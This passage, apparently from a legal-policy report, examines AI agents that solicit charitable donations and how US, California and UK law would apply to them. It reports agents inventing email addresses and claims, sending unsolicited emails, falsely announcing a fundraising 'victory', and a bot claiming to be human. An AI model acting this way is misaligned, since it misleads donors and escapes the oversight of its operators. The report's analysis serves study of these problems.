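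Websites often blocked the agents. o1 commented on Reddit to earn the standing it needed to post a fundraising appeal, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot. By the last day, the team could not use either of its Twitter accounts. The Claude models refused to tick boxes marked "I am not a robot".

Claude 3.7 Sonnet then decided to thank donors by email, because people who get thanked are more likely to give again. It wrote the message and made up an address to send it to. A human had to point out that the address did not exist.

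A critic writing in *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities and used the EA* calculated that each agent raised an average of $8.27 an hour, and guessed that the project used more resources than it raised. The operator paid for the agents in this case. The objection would be serious if the charities had paid, as Givzey's clients do.

### Emails to strangers

After the fundraiser, AI Village gave its agents other goals, and some of these goals involved writing to people who had never heard of the project. In October 2025 the agents emailed more than 50 nonprofits while trying to reduce poverty and got no replies, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025). Over one two-week period, the Claude agents sent about 300 emails to nonprofits and game journalists. Most of the emails contained factual errors or fabrications, but the harm was limited because most of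 the addresses were also made up.

On Christmas Day 2025, the AI Village agents' goal was to perform random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 found an email address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, in the public record of a software change and sent him an effusive thank-you note, which made him furious. Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The email was signed with the model's name and said it came from an AI, so Pike was not deceived about the sender. Disclosure did not help because he did not want the message at all.

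Willison argued that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied that the team had now instructed the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and that it probably should have done so sooner. Willison at first thought disabling the agents' email accounts would be better, but then realised that an agent with a web browser could register for a new one.

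By the time of the 2026 fundraiser, the instruction had become a rule. In gemini-3-1-pro's *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, one of the agents described it as "No unsolicited outreach to humans without explicit prior approval." The rule also covered posts on sites such as Reddit and the Effective Altruism Forum. It is stricter than American law, which generally lets a charity email strangers without asking them first.

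### The 2026 campaign

For the project's first anniversary, in April 2026, a new team of agents picked Doctors Without Borders (MSF). Claude Opus 4.6 created a donation page on Every.org. The agents also made a 29-page campaign site, two videos, a quiz, a memory game and a poem that readers could unlock once donations reached $500.

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, reports that the agents did most of their promotion to other AIs, a habit they had picked up the week before, so much of it never reached people who might give. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. gemini-3-1-pro's post *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!* addressed both people and agents: "Are you an agent? Tell your human to donate!"

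Asking another agent for a donation may have worked at least once. A donor comment on the Every.org page is signed by another instance of Claude Opus 4.6 and "his principal Evan". Disclosure rules assume that the person who pays has seen or heard the request. If one agent asks another, and the second summarises the request for its owner, the first could make every required disclosure without any of them reaching the donor.

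Tekofsky, who works on the project, mainly attributes the lower total to a smaller audience. In 2025 most donations came from people watching the agents, and viewers could join the chat to encourage and help them. In 2026 only agents could use the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, another model-written summary, adds that approvals for outreach were slow. A bug also lost all the requests the agents made on the first day of a new approval system.

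The explanation is plausible, but the two campaigns also supported different charities under different rules, so it is hard to know how much each change mattered. Tekofsky warns against treating them as a controlled comparison. The comments on the donation page fit her account. One donor called the agents "the trailblazers of a great experiment", and another wrote, "Anything that thinks is my brother." These donors knew they were dealing with AI and seem to have given partly for that reason. The 17 donors, who gave $30 each on average, are poor evidence of how the public would respond to an appeal from software.

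### What the agents told donors

The agents disclosed that they were AI, but did not always say who ran them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced itself as one of a group of AI agents and named AI Digest as the operator. The donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, belongs to an account called claude.opus.46.model and describes AI Village as "a community of AI agents". It links to the campaign site but does not name AI Digest or Sage. A donor could easily conclude that Anthropic was responsible for the appeal. Willison saw some commenters make that mistake after the Christmas emails, blaming Anthropic for messages it had not sent.

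Their claims about impact were looser. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called MSF's work one of the best uses of donations "according to EA-aligned analysis", but didn't say whose analysis. In a forum update, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) wrote that every contribution "goes directly to emergency medical care", but a gift to MSF's general funds can also pay for offices and fundraising. This claim is still far milder than what ACS told donors about pain medicine, because MSF does provide a great deal of emergency care.

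The agents also announced publicly that they had beaten the previous year's total of $232, a figure one of them had seen on an old fundraising page. The true total was $1,984. Binksmith corrected them partway through the campaign, after they had published the "victory". The mistake probably cost donors nothing, but it shows how the knowledge requirement in *Madigan* could be difficult to apply. The operator knew the real total and the agents did not, so perhaps nobody both knew the truth and made the false statement.

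A supporter with the username Minuteandone did much of the checking. This person noticed that links under the videos didn't work, and complained that an automatic thank-you letter generator felt "kinda like your lying", since the letters were neither personal nor from the agents. The agents fixed these problems quickly. A charity would normally have someone check such things before the public saw them.

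### Who the solicitor was

No charity hired the agents, so there was no paid solicitor in the usual sense. That leaves at least four candidates for the role of solicitor:

- **The agent.** Claude Opus 4.6 created the page and Claude Sonnet 4.6 posted an appeal, but software is not a legal person.
- **The developer.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied general-purpose models. They did not set the fundraising goal, and nothing suggests that they saw the appeals. It would be odd to treat them as fundraisers for MSF because a customer used their products this way.
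- **The operator.** AI Digest set the goal, provided the computers and email accounts, and could change the agents' instructions at any time.
- **The donation page's host.** JustGiving and Every.org collected the gifts but did not start the campaigns.

The operator, AI Digest, is the best candidate for the party making the requests. When an organisation tells software to raise as much money as it can and gives it the means to do so, requests for money are the intended result. AI Digest could object that nobody there chose MSF or wrote the appeal, but the requests would still be what it set the agents up to produce. The argument is stronger for any outreach that staff approved in advance. A court would probably treat the agents as AI Digest's tools, much as it would treat a fundraiser's automatic dialling system.

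This makes AI Digest something like a volunteer. MSF did not pay it, so it would not have to register as a commercial fundraiser or post a bond. California's bans on misrepresentation would still apply to it, so it could be responsible for a false claim by one of its agents. The FTC would usually have no power over it, because Sage is a nonprofit.

If a court rejected this reasoning, there might be no solicitor. The company hosting the donation page would still be regulated, because a separate California law covers websites that host such campaigns.

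### California's platform law

California passed the first American law on online fundraising platforms, AB 488, in 2021. The state did not publish final regulations until March 2024, and the requirements took effect in stages up to January 2025 (Jeffrey, Tom and Okeani, 2024, *AB 488*). The law covers anyone who offers an internet platform to Californians and "performs, permits, or otherwise enables" solicitation there. A platform can therefore have duties even if it never solicits gifts itself.

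The regulations sort platforms' activities into five types, mainly because the rules on disclosure and payment differ among them.

| Type | What the platform does | When it must pay the charity |
|---|---|---|
| A | Names charities and invites users to give to them | Within 30 days after the end of the month of the gift, or 45 days if the charity has not consented |
| B | Lets users create campaigns for charities | Same as type A |
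| C | Lets users choose a charity to benefit from their purchases or other activity | Generally every quarter |
| D | Chooses the charity that benefits from users' purchases or other activity | Generally every quarter |
| E | Supplies software that charities customise for their own appeals | Usually within five business days |

Under the California Attorney General's *Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act* and its regulations, a platform pays $625 a year to register and must file an annual report on its donations and fees. The platform becomes a trustee under the attorney general's supervision and must keep donors' money separate from its own.

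A platform normally needs a charity's written consent before using the charity's name in an appeal. Types A, B and C do not need consent if they meet several conditions. The platform may use only basic public information about the charity and must tell donors that the charity has not given permission. If the charity asks to be removed, the platform must remove it within three business days of verifying the request.

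Before someone completes a donation on a type A or B platform, they must be able to find out:

- who will receive the payment first
- why the money might not reach the charity
- how long payment can take
- what fees the platform or its partners charge, apart from card processing
- whether the gift is tax-deductible.

The platform must send a tax receipt within five business days. It must also let donors check whether the money went to the charity they chose or to a substitute.

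In a "peer-to-peer" campaign, the type B activity, somebody raises money for a charity through a platform. An organiser who receives the donations personally must pass the money on within ten business days or register with the state as a trustee.

The law's most troublesome provision, meant to protect gifts, banned raising money for charities that were not in "good standing" with tax authorities and the attorney general. Wu (2026) reports in *California Amended Key Fundraising Platform Rules* that thousands of charities lost access to online donations, often because of minor paperwork problems that took months to fix.

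AB 2221, which the governor signed on September 27, 2026, is meant to fix this. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *AB 2221* (2026), the bill removes federal tax status from the test. It also requires the state to send two warnings, each with 60 days to respond, before a registration becomes delinquent. Platforms will have to explain to donors what happens to a gift that can't go to the intended charity. The changes should take effect on January 1, 2027, the date that the California Franchise Tax Board's *Charitable Fundraising Platform* (2026) gave for an earlier draft.

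### The AI Village page under California law

Every.org appears to be both a type A and a type B platform, since it names charities and hosts campaigns that users create. For any Californian who saw the page, it would have had to provide the usual disclosures and send the money to MSF on time, no matter who or what wrote the appeal.

It is less clear whether the campaign was peer-to-peer. The law defines a peer-to-peer campaign as one "created by a person", and Claude Opus 4.6 is not a person. The sensible reading is that AI Digest created the campaign using software. If a court read the definition literally, Every.org would still have type A duties because it invited users to give to MSF by name.

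The answer would affect how much control MSF had over the text. If MSF had not consented to the use of its name, Every.org would have to tell donors so. In a peer-to-peer campaign, Every.org would also have to say that MSF had not reviewed what the campaign's creator wrote. That warning would be useful on an AI-written appeal, but it might not apply on the literal reading.

Consent agreements must let a charity review and approve information about itself, except in peer-to-peer campaigns. If MSF had consented, the literal reading, under which the campaign isn't peer-to-peer, would oddly give it the right to check what the agent writes before donors see it. The sensible reading treats the campaign as peer-to-peer, so MSF would not have that right.

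The payment rules help test a promise the agents made repeatedly. gemini-3-1-pro wrote that "100% of the funds go directly to MSF" through Every.org or MSF's own donation system, DonorDrive, and that the agents never touched the money. Every.org could lawfully hold a gift made on April 10 until May 30 if MSF had consented, or until June 14 if it had not. DonorDrive would probably fall under type E, which has a limit of five business days. If a card company took its usual fee, MSF would receive slightly less than 100%, and California does not require platforms to disclose that fee to donors.

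Another rule would have helped the nurse if Ella's university had been raising money through such a platform. Platforms that let donors or campaign organisers designate gifts for a particular use must warn donors that the charity may spend the money on something else, unless the charity has approved the appeal or agreed in advance to respect such wishes. An agent could easily write "your gift will fund the training ward" without knowing whether the charity had agreed to that.

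AI Digest itself might count as a platform. Its agents built a website that named MSF and asked visitors to donate, and the law exempts a charity's own site only if the charity raises money for itself. Jeffrey and colleagues warn that the definition may cover organisations that don't think of themselves as platforms. If it covered AI Digest, the registration fee would have been $625, more than the agents raised in total. AI Digest could reply that its site only linked to places where people could give, which seems the better reading.

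None of the required donor disclosures would reveal that an AI wrote the appeal or who operated it. AB 2221 does not mention AI either, although the legislature passed it months after the AI Village campaign. The attorney general could partly address this without a new statute, because the law allows regulations that add new kinds of platform activity "to address changes in technology". Requiring platforms to collect the name of a human or organisation behind each AI-run account would cost platforms little, and donors would not have to guess who was behind it. It is uncertain whether the existing power extends to this requirement.

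### Agents that ask for themselves

Some agents ask for money for themselves. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot on X created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, which received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in 2024. Software can't own property, so a gift to a bot is presumably, in law, a gift to whoever controls its wallet, or to someone for whom that person holds the money.

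Later appeals have been smaller and more desperate. Roumy's *I'm an AI Agent with 60 Hours to Earn $1 or Get Shut Down*, written in the voice of an agent called Pip, asks readers to send one dollar in cryptocurrency so that "Pip lives". In dohko's *I'm an AI trying to survive*, another agent says it needs $140 for servers before the end of April 2026 or it will "stop existing".

This kind of work may not bring in much money. In Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, an operator in Poland describes giving an agent about $21.50 in cryptocurrency and telling it to cover its own costs. After a month it had made $1.11, while its server cost roughly $10 a day.

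Charity law doesn't cover these appeals unless the operator claims a charitable purpose, such as public research. Pip's readers are paying to keep one person's software running, which is closer to tipping a street performer than donating to a charity. The operator doesn't have to register, and California's platform law doesn't protect the money, since no charity is supposed to receive it.

Ordinary fraud law still applies. An operator who invented the shutdown to get money could face a lawsuit or prosecution, and so could a person who wrote the appeal while pretending to be an AI. State consumer protection laws may also apply, but many focus on sales, so they might not cover a request for a gift. The FTC could pursue an operator who seeks a profit, though it would rarely do so over losses of one dollar each.

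If the threat is real, the appeal is much harder to object to. Pip openly writes that "My user Deek" set the deadline. Roumy could cancel the shutdown at any time, so the emergency is artificial, but readers have been told the truth. Even if the appeal works by making people feel responsible for a death, it contains no false statement to punish under fraud law.

It can also be hard to tell whether the one asking is an AI. In September 2026, Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* published two emails purportedly written by AI agents. In the first, an agent called Tenner said its operator had given it 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and had forbidden it to deny being an AI if anyone sincerely asked. Schneier replied "Possibly" when a reader suggested that a human might be behind such messages.

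Tenner did not ask for money but complained that websites are as quick to block bots that identify themselves as bots that don't. o1's suspension from Reddit suggests a similar problem. Websites have good reasons to keep out automated appeals, but if they treat honest and dishonest agents alike, an operator who wants to reach donors has an incentive to let their agent pass as human.

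## The United Kingdom's fundraising code and its AI guidance

The Fundraising Regulator, set up in January 2016, writes the United Kingdom's code of fundraising practice and investigates complaints about how charities ask for money. Since December 2025, it has also advised charities on how the code applies to AI. Its *FPS Evaluation Report* (2020) describes it as an "independent, non-statutory body". Two sets of binding rules also matter for AI agents. The Charities Act 1992 requires paid fundraisers to disclose their pay, and the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 require consent for many messages and calls.

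### What a paid solicitor must reveal

In England and Wales, the *Charities Act 1992* requires something close to the disclosure that the US Supreme Court struck down in *Riley*. When paid fundraisers ask for money for a charity, they must name the charity, explain how their pay is worked out and state how much they will receive for the appeal. If they don't yet know the amount, they must estimate it as accurately as reasonably possible.

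The figure describes the current appeal, so it avoids one flaw in North Carolina's rule, which used the average from past campaigns. It also suits a vendor on a fixed fee better than Arkansas's percentage does, because the agent could say that the university pays the company about £50,000 a year. It is harder to decide what counts as "the appeal", because the Act defines it as a campaign or other fundraising venture, and an agent that writes to the same thousand people every month may never reach the end of one.

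If someone gives £100 or more by phone, the solicitor must also send them a written statement within seven days, with details of their right to cancel and get a refund. This duty covers only requests made "orally", so it would apply if Ella phoned the nurse but not if she sent a text.

Leaving out the statement is a criminal offence, punishable by a fine. An English prosecutor would not have to show that anyone knew an AI agent had dropped the statement, whereas in *Madigan* Illinois had to prove that the fundraiser knew its claims were false. The solicitor has a defence if it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, so the vendor would need evidence such as test results and logs. If someone else was at fault, such as a university employee who deleted the statement from the agent's instructions, that person would be guilty.

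Another section of the *Charities Act 1992* forbids paid fundraisers from asking for money without an agreement with the charity. A vendor could try to avoid these duties by arguing, as Givzey could in California, that its client is the one asking for money. Northern Ireland has no equivalent legislation.

### A code built on principles

The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It is "not legally binding", but it covers charitable fundraising throughout the UK, including by organisations that have not registered with the regulator. It applies to English universities, whereas many American states exempt universities from registering.

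The revised code has fewer rules than the 2019 version and relies more on words such as "reasonable" and "proportionate". For example, the earlier edition said that charities should not pay fundraisers "excessive amounts", according to Withers' *Fundraising Regulator Publishes A New Code Of Fundraising Practice* (2025). The new one tells charities to give "appropriate consideration" to how they pay them. The regulator wants the rules to apply to new methods without needing specific advice for each. That should help with AI, because nobody has to decide whether a synthetic voice is "prerecorded" before asking whether a call put undue pressure on someone. However, a charity may not learn what counts as "reasonable" until somebody complains.

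The code's example of a misleading appeal is a claim that a donation will go to a restricted purpose when the charity might use it for something else. If the university could spend the nurse's gift elsewhere, Ella's promise about the ward broke the rule against misleading appeals, whether or not anyone at the university knew about the promise. The code also requires appropriate evidence for any claim that people are likely to take literally. The newsletters Ella drew on might be good evidence that the ward exists, but not that the nurse's gift would pay for it.

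The pre-ticked box for a monthly gift also looks hard to defend. Fundraisers must take reasonable steps to help donors make an informed decision and not take advantage of their mistakes. A university that noticed the nurse had meant to give once, and kept charging her anyway, would be taking advantage of her mistake.

At the start of a fundraising call, the caller must check that the person is happy to talk and make clear that they will be asked for money. The caller may ask for money at most three times during the call. Software can keep count more reliably than a tired caller, but someone has to decide whether a heavy hint counts as a request.

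Unlike California's bans on misrepresentation, the code also covers pressure that involves no falsehood. It bars fundraisers from exploiting a donor's trust, lack of knowledge or vulnerable circumstances, so an accurate message that exploits a widow's grief could break it. The section on street and doorstep collections also bans behaviour that is "manipulative" or tries to make people feel guilty. An agent that sends texts would have to meet the more general standards.

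### Stopping a named charity

The regulator also runs the Fundraising Preference Service, which lets people stop direct marketing from charities they name. According to the Fundraising Regulator's *Manage unwanted charity communications*, a person can block post, emails, texts or phone calls from up to ten charities in one visit to the website. They can also make a request on behalf of a relative or someone they care for, and a request overrides any consent given earlier.

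When the service began in July 2017, charities had 28 days to comply. After that, according to UK Fundraising's *Fundraising Preference Service goes live* (2017), the regulator could contact the charity and, if it still failed to comply, refer it to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law.

The service would be useful against an AI agent because the donor doesn't have to persuade the agent to stop. Under the FCC's latest order, an American caller can sometimes ignore an opt-out sent by the wrong route. The British service lets people opt out by a route the charity doesn't control. A charity that receives a request would still have to pass it on to any vendor holding a copy of its donor list.

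The service has some gaps. It covers messages that contain a "fundraising ask", so it might not stop birthday greetings that prepare a donor for a later request. It does not list direct messages on social media among the channels people can block. It also covers only charities registered with the Charity Commissions for England and Wales or Northern Ireland. The code lists English universities as exempt charities, separately from registered ones, so a graduate of an English university probably couldn't use the service to stop the university's agent from contacting her. She would have to tell the university directly.

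### The AI guidance

The Fundraising Regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising*, published on 8 December 2025, makes charities "responsible and accountable" for their use of AI and everything it produces. This includes AI that a third-party fundraiser uses on the charity's behalf. So under the code, the university would be responsible for what Ella wrote about the ward even if the vendor built and ran her. The guidance also addresses third-party fundraisers directly, so the vendor might be responsible too.

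The regulator recommends that charities assess the risks before using any AI tool and involve the whole board of trustees in strategic decisions, so that knowledge of AI isn't confined to one or two people. It also recommends that they publish a policy on how they use AI, particularly if they use chatbots to raise money.

Under the guidance, a charity must be more transparent when the risk of misleading donors is greater. A published policy is sometimes enough, but in other cases the charity must give precise information about a particular use of AI. The guidance does not require every AI agent to disclose that it is AI. Kieron James, a member of the regulator's board, confirms in *New guidance to support charities using AI in fundraising* that not every use needs a label.

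This sensibly distinguishes a letter that a fundraiser drafted with software and signed from a lifelike voice that gives only a first name. The letter probably needs no label, but the voice would mislead many people without one. Ella's opening text called her an AI engagement officer, which should be enough disclosure at that point. It is less clear that a birthday greeting six months later, signed only "Ella", is enough.

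The weakness is that the charity judges the risk first and has a reason to judge it low, since some donors say they would give less if they knew about the AI.

The guidance tells charities to have a person check AI-generated content before they use it. This is impossible for replies that an agent writes within seconds, so charities must monitor and audit AI that works without immediate oversight, such as chatbots and "telephone voicebots". Messages that an agent starts a conversation with could wait for approval. On that reading, Illinois Tech's unreviewed year-end video would have fallen short of the guidance.

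The regulator doesn't say how much monitoring is enough. Suppose an agent sends one message a month to each of 1,000 donors and makes a serious mistake in one message out of every thousand. It would make 12 serious mistakes in 12,000 messages a year. If staff read a random 5% of the messages, about 12 a week, they would have a slightly less than even chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. An audit would need to search for risky claims, such as promises about how the charity will spend a gift, as well as read a random sample.

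The guidance recommends against letting AI make automated decisions about fundraising without adequate human oversight. Givzey's system seems to make such a decision when it determines whether a donor's next message should ask for money, but this part of the guidance is only a recommendation.

In September 2026 the regulator addressed the companies and consultants that advise charities on AI. Its policy director, Paul Winyard, wrote in *Support and advice for fundraisers should reflect our AI guidance* that they were "strongly encouraged" to reflect the guidance in their advice, but acknowledged that the regulator may have no authority over them. The code does cover third-party fundraisers, including vendors whose agents ask for donations. Firms that only give advice or sell software face pressure mainly from clients, who must answer for the results.

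### Donors in vulnerable circumstances

The Fundraising Regulator's *Donors in vulnerable circumstances*, published in January 2026, defines vulnerability as being "especially susceptible to harm" because of personal circumstances. A charity must refuse a gift if it knows or reasonably believes that the donor can't make an informed decision, and return the gift if it finds out later. Fundraisers should watch for signs that someone has difficulty remembering, understanding, communicating or weighing up options, and should not assume that people are vulnerable because they are old or disabled.

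An experienced caller might hear confusion in a donor's voice. A text-based agent has fewer cues, but it has a complete record of the conversation. It could notice that a donor had asked the same question three times or had given twice in a week without seeming to remember the first gift. If a donor kept asking the agent about its children after it had explained that it was software, a person should probably take over before the agent asked for money.

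The same ability could help an operator exploit people, since an agent that can detect confusion can also detect who is easiest to persuade. The code forbids this, but the regulator would have trouble detecting it from complaints, because the people affected might not realise anything was wrong. The regulator would need the agent's logs and instructions. The AI guidance asks charities to keep records of their checks and decisions where this is proportionate to the risk, but does not specifically require them to keep full conversations.

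### Consent to messages and calls

Under the 2003 regulations, an organisation normally needs a person's consent before sending them marketing by email, text or direct message on social media. A charity's news about its programmes also counts as marketing, so Ella would need consent for a chatty text about campus as well as for an appeal. In the United States, Ella could usually send both to people on a donor list without consent.

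Since 5 February 2026, charities have had an exception known as the charitable purposes soft opt-in. The ICO's *How do we comply with the PECR electronic mail marketing rules?* explains that a charity can send marketing without consent if it meets these conditions:

- It collected the contact details directly from the person, on or after 5 February 2026.
- The person was expressing interest in its charitable purposes, or offering or giving support.
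- The message's only purpose is to further the charity's own charitable purposes.
- The person had a simple way to opt out when giving the details, and has one in every message.

Charities still need consent for their existing supporter lists, as Lewis Silkin's *The charitable purposes soft opt-in* (2026) points out. The change could nevertheless be worth an extra £290 million a year to them, according to an estimate cited in Civil Society's *Fundraising Regulator publishes soft opt-in guide for charities* (2026).

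If the nurse had studied in England, Ella could not have relied on the exception to text her, because the nurse gave her number three years ago. Even if she had signed up for a reunion this summer, the university would have to show that signing up expressed an interest in its charitable purposes. The ICO accepts a request for updates about a wildlife charity's work as showing such an interest, but not an email address entered to use the wifi in a charity's café, and signing up for a reunion falls somewhere between the two.

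Ella could write to the nurse if the nurse made a new gift on the university's own website and left a clear opt-out box unticked, but not if the nurse gave through a separate fundraising platform, because the university would not have collected the details itself. An operator such as AI Digest couldn't use the exception to raise money for MSF, since it covers only a charity's messages about its own work.

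The ICO holds the organisation that sends a message responsible for it, along with the one that asked for it. It normally excuses a bulk-email service that only delivers the messages. A vendor whose agent writes the messages would probably share the liability.

The soft opt-in does not cover phone calls. In many cases charities may make live calls without prior consent, but they need consent for automated calls. The ICO has taken much the same view of soundboards as the FTC. The ICO's *Warning over robo calls as energy firms fined half a million pounds* (2025) reports fines totalling £550,000 for two companies whose overseas agents played clips recorded by voice actors. People who answered thought they were talking to "Jo, Helen or Ian" from the UK. In July 2026 the ICO fined two more companies a total of £370,000. One had often used similar software, according to the ICO's *Two home improvement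 companies fined £370,000 for nuisance calls targeting vulnerable people* (2026).

A call from an AI voice that composes its replies doesn't clearly count as either live or automated. The ICO's *What are live direct marketing calls?* describes a live call as one where "a live person is speaking", which excludes software. But it describes automated calls as those that play "a recorded message", which an AI agent may not do. The ICO would probably treat AI calls as automated, since otherwise a caller could avoid the need for consent by removing the human operator. Until the ICO or a court decides, a charity would be wise to get consent.

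### What Ella would have to say

An agent that asked an English donor for money would have to make several disclosures, but only some of them are legal duties.

| What the donor should learn | Where the duty comes from | Is it legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| The charity's name, and how and how much it pays the vendor | Charities Act 1992, if the vendor is a paid solicitor | Yes |
| Who sent an email or text, and how to opt out | The 2003 regulations | Yes |
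| That a phone call will include a request for money | The code | No |
| That the agent is an AI | The AI guidance, where silence would risk misleading donors | No |

The British rules therefore do more to ensure that donors are told the financial facts than that they are told they are talking to software. No rule specifically requires an agent to reveal that its operator has set it up to obtain a monthly gift, although concealing this could break the code's general rule against misleading donors by leaving out information.

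If Ella passed for a human, the nurse could complain to the regulator. The regulator would let the university explain itself and would usually publish the result if it found a breach. It might also tell a registered charity to remove the Fundraising Badge, a logo showing commitment to the code, from its materials. Birketts' *Fundraising Preference Service launched* notes that the regulator cannot issue fines.

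According to Mondaq's *Fundraising Regulator issues investigation report emphasising importance of being clear*, the regulator found that the charity Anaphylaxis UK had misled donors to a memorial fund and had not used their gifts for the intended purpose. The regulator recommended that the charity review its spending and communicate better with donors who may be vulnerable. A university that had wrongly promised money to a training ward could expect similar recommendations.

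Publicity is a serious penalty for a charity that depends on its reputation, and perhaps for a vendor that needs charities as clients. It would have done little to stop a company like ACS. Fines from the ICO for unlawful calls and prosecution for missing pay statements would matter more to such a company, but neither applies just because an agent passes as human.

An unpaid operator like AI Digest would not owe donors a statement about pay, and it would have even less to lose because it would have no contract or badge. The charity might have to act for itself, using its right under English law to prevent fundraising it has not authorised.

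## California's bot law, the EU AI Act and the duty to say "I am an AI"

The British guidance leaves each charity to judge whether its donors need to know that they are dealing with an AI. Several American states and the European Union have made disclosure a legal duty. The American laws mostly cover buying and selling, so they often don't require an agent to disclose that it is an AI when it asks for a donation, even where they would if it were selling something. The European rule applies to almost any conversation.

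### California's 2019 bot law

California was the first state to restrict undisclosed bots, in a law that took effect on July 1, 2019. According to the statute's text in Legalfina's *Section § 17940*, a person breaks the law only if all of these conditions are met:

- The person uses a bot, meaning an automated online account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person".
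- The bot communicates "online" with someone in California.
- The person intends to mislead the other party about the bot's artificial identity.
- The purpose is to knowingly deceive the other party about the content of the communication.
- The aim is to bring about a commercial sale of goods or services, or to sway someone's vote in an election.

The law bans one kind of deception, and anyone who clearly discloses the bot escapes liability. It does not require bots in general to identify themselves.

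A plain donation almost certainly fails the last condition. The nurse would receive no goods or services for her $100, and legislators could have added gifts to the list if they had wanted to cover them. But charities also sell things, and an agent that offers tickets to a reunion dinner is prompting a purchase. A membership that comes with a magazine and a parking permit could count as a donation or a purchase.

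"Online" means appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. A video avatar like Fundraise Up's Gloria, which talks to visitors on a charity's website, would meet that definition. A text message or phone call reaches one person privately, and an email is much the same, so Givzey's texts and emails would probably fall outside the law even if they offered dinner tickets.

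The two conditions about deception are hard to prove. If Ella posed as a nursing student but described the ward accurately, a prosecutor would have to argue that the invented student was part of the "content". Software can also falsely claim to be human when its operator doesn't want it to. *AB 410* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes WIRED magazine's test of a customer service bot from Bland AI. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but it was easily talked into claiming to be human.

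The law's definition of "person" also creates a problem because it includes corporations. A university could argue that its agent's posts are the result of a person, the university itself, and that the agent is therefore not a bot. A court would probably reject this argument, since it would exempt nearly every bot that an organisation runs.

Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes that the law gives individuals no right to sue, although they may try to bring claims under California's unfair competition law.

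### What California has tried since

The committee was analysing AB 410, a 2025 bill that would have solved most of these problems for donors. The committee's proposed version covered any autonomous bot that could reasonably pass for human. Anyone using one would have had to ensure that it said it was a bot on first contact, answered truthfully when asked, and did not try to mislead people about what it was. These duties would have applied without the existing law's conditions about a purchase or vote and both kinds of intent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the bill on free speech grounds.

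The Assembly passed AB 410, but a Senate committee held the bill in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The history note in Counsel Stack's *California § 17941* (2026) lists only the 2018 enactment, so the section's original wording still applies.

California then passed a narrower law on customer service chatbots, which the governor signed on September 28, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a large business may not present such a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. Proof of intent is not required. The disclosure must be in the same medium as the conversation, so a notice on a website would not make up for a misleading phone call.

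The new law also requires that, during business hours, the company make a good faith effort to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of a request, or offer an appointment within one business day. Illinois Tech already lets its donors ask for a human, but it does so voluntarily.

AB 1609 does little for donors because it covers only customer service related to goods or services, at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Some private universities take in that much, but even if a court treated one as a "business", a request for a gift would not be customer service.

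One older California rule does seem to cover charities. According to the committee's analysis, anyone who uses an automatic device to dial people and play them a message must first have a live person name the organisation and ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the recording. That person must also say whether the recording uses an artificial voice. A charity using a voice agent would therefore have to hire someone to introduce it on every call, which would remove much of the saving from using the agent. But the rule refers to a "prerecorded message", so, as with the FTC's telemarketing rule, it is unclear whether it covers speech composed during the call.

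### Maine and Utah

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists state disclosure laws roughly from broad to narrow, with Maine's first. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) covers chatbots and "any other computer technology" that a person uses for trade and commerce with a consumer. If a reasonable consumer might think they were dealing with a human, whoever uses the technology must clearly tell the consumer that they are not. The law has applied since September 24, 2025, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025).

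Maine's law avoids most of the weaknesses of California's bot law. It covers voice as well as text, applies whether or not anyone meant to deceive, and has no exemption for nonprofits. But it takes its definition of "trade" and "commerce" from the state's general consumer protection statute, and it is not clear that a request for a gift counts as either. A regulator could point out that the vendor is in business, but the vendor's customer is the university, and the law concerns trade "with a consumer".

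Maine's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. Consumers may also sue, according to the law firm Verrill (2025), though Cooley describes that right as limited. If Ella sold dinner tickets to 500 alumni in Maine while passing as human, and each conversation counted as one violation, the penalties could reach $500,000. A similar Illinois bill that explicitly named AI agents failed, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

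Under Utah Code's *Required disclosures* (2025), a supplier using generative AI in a consumer transaction generally has to disclose it only if the other person asks, and the question must be "clear and unambiguous". "Am I talking to a real person?" would surely count. People who provide services in regulated occupations have a stricter duty to disclose prominently in some cases.

An operator that doesn't want to rely on its agent to recognise when someone asks whether it is an AI can use Utah's safe harbour. Under Utah Code (2025), the division that enforces the rule cannot act if the AI clearly discloses what it is at the outset and throughout the interaction. The words "artificial intelligence assistant" are enough. Otherwise the division can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation (Orrick, *Utah enacts AI disclosure law for consumer transactions*, 2025).

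This helps donors only if a donation counts as a "consumer transaction", another term borrowed from an older statute. If the term covers only sales, Ella could ignore the question. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a companion Utah law from the same year, SB 271, restricts the unauthorised use of someone's identity in fundraising, including through generative AI. An agent that imitated a famous graduate's voice without permission could break that law, but an invented "Ella" would not be using anyone's identity.

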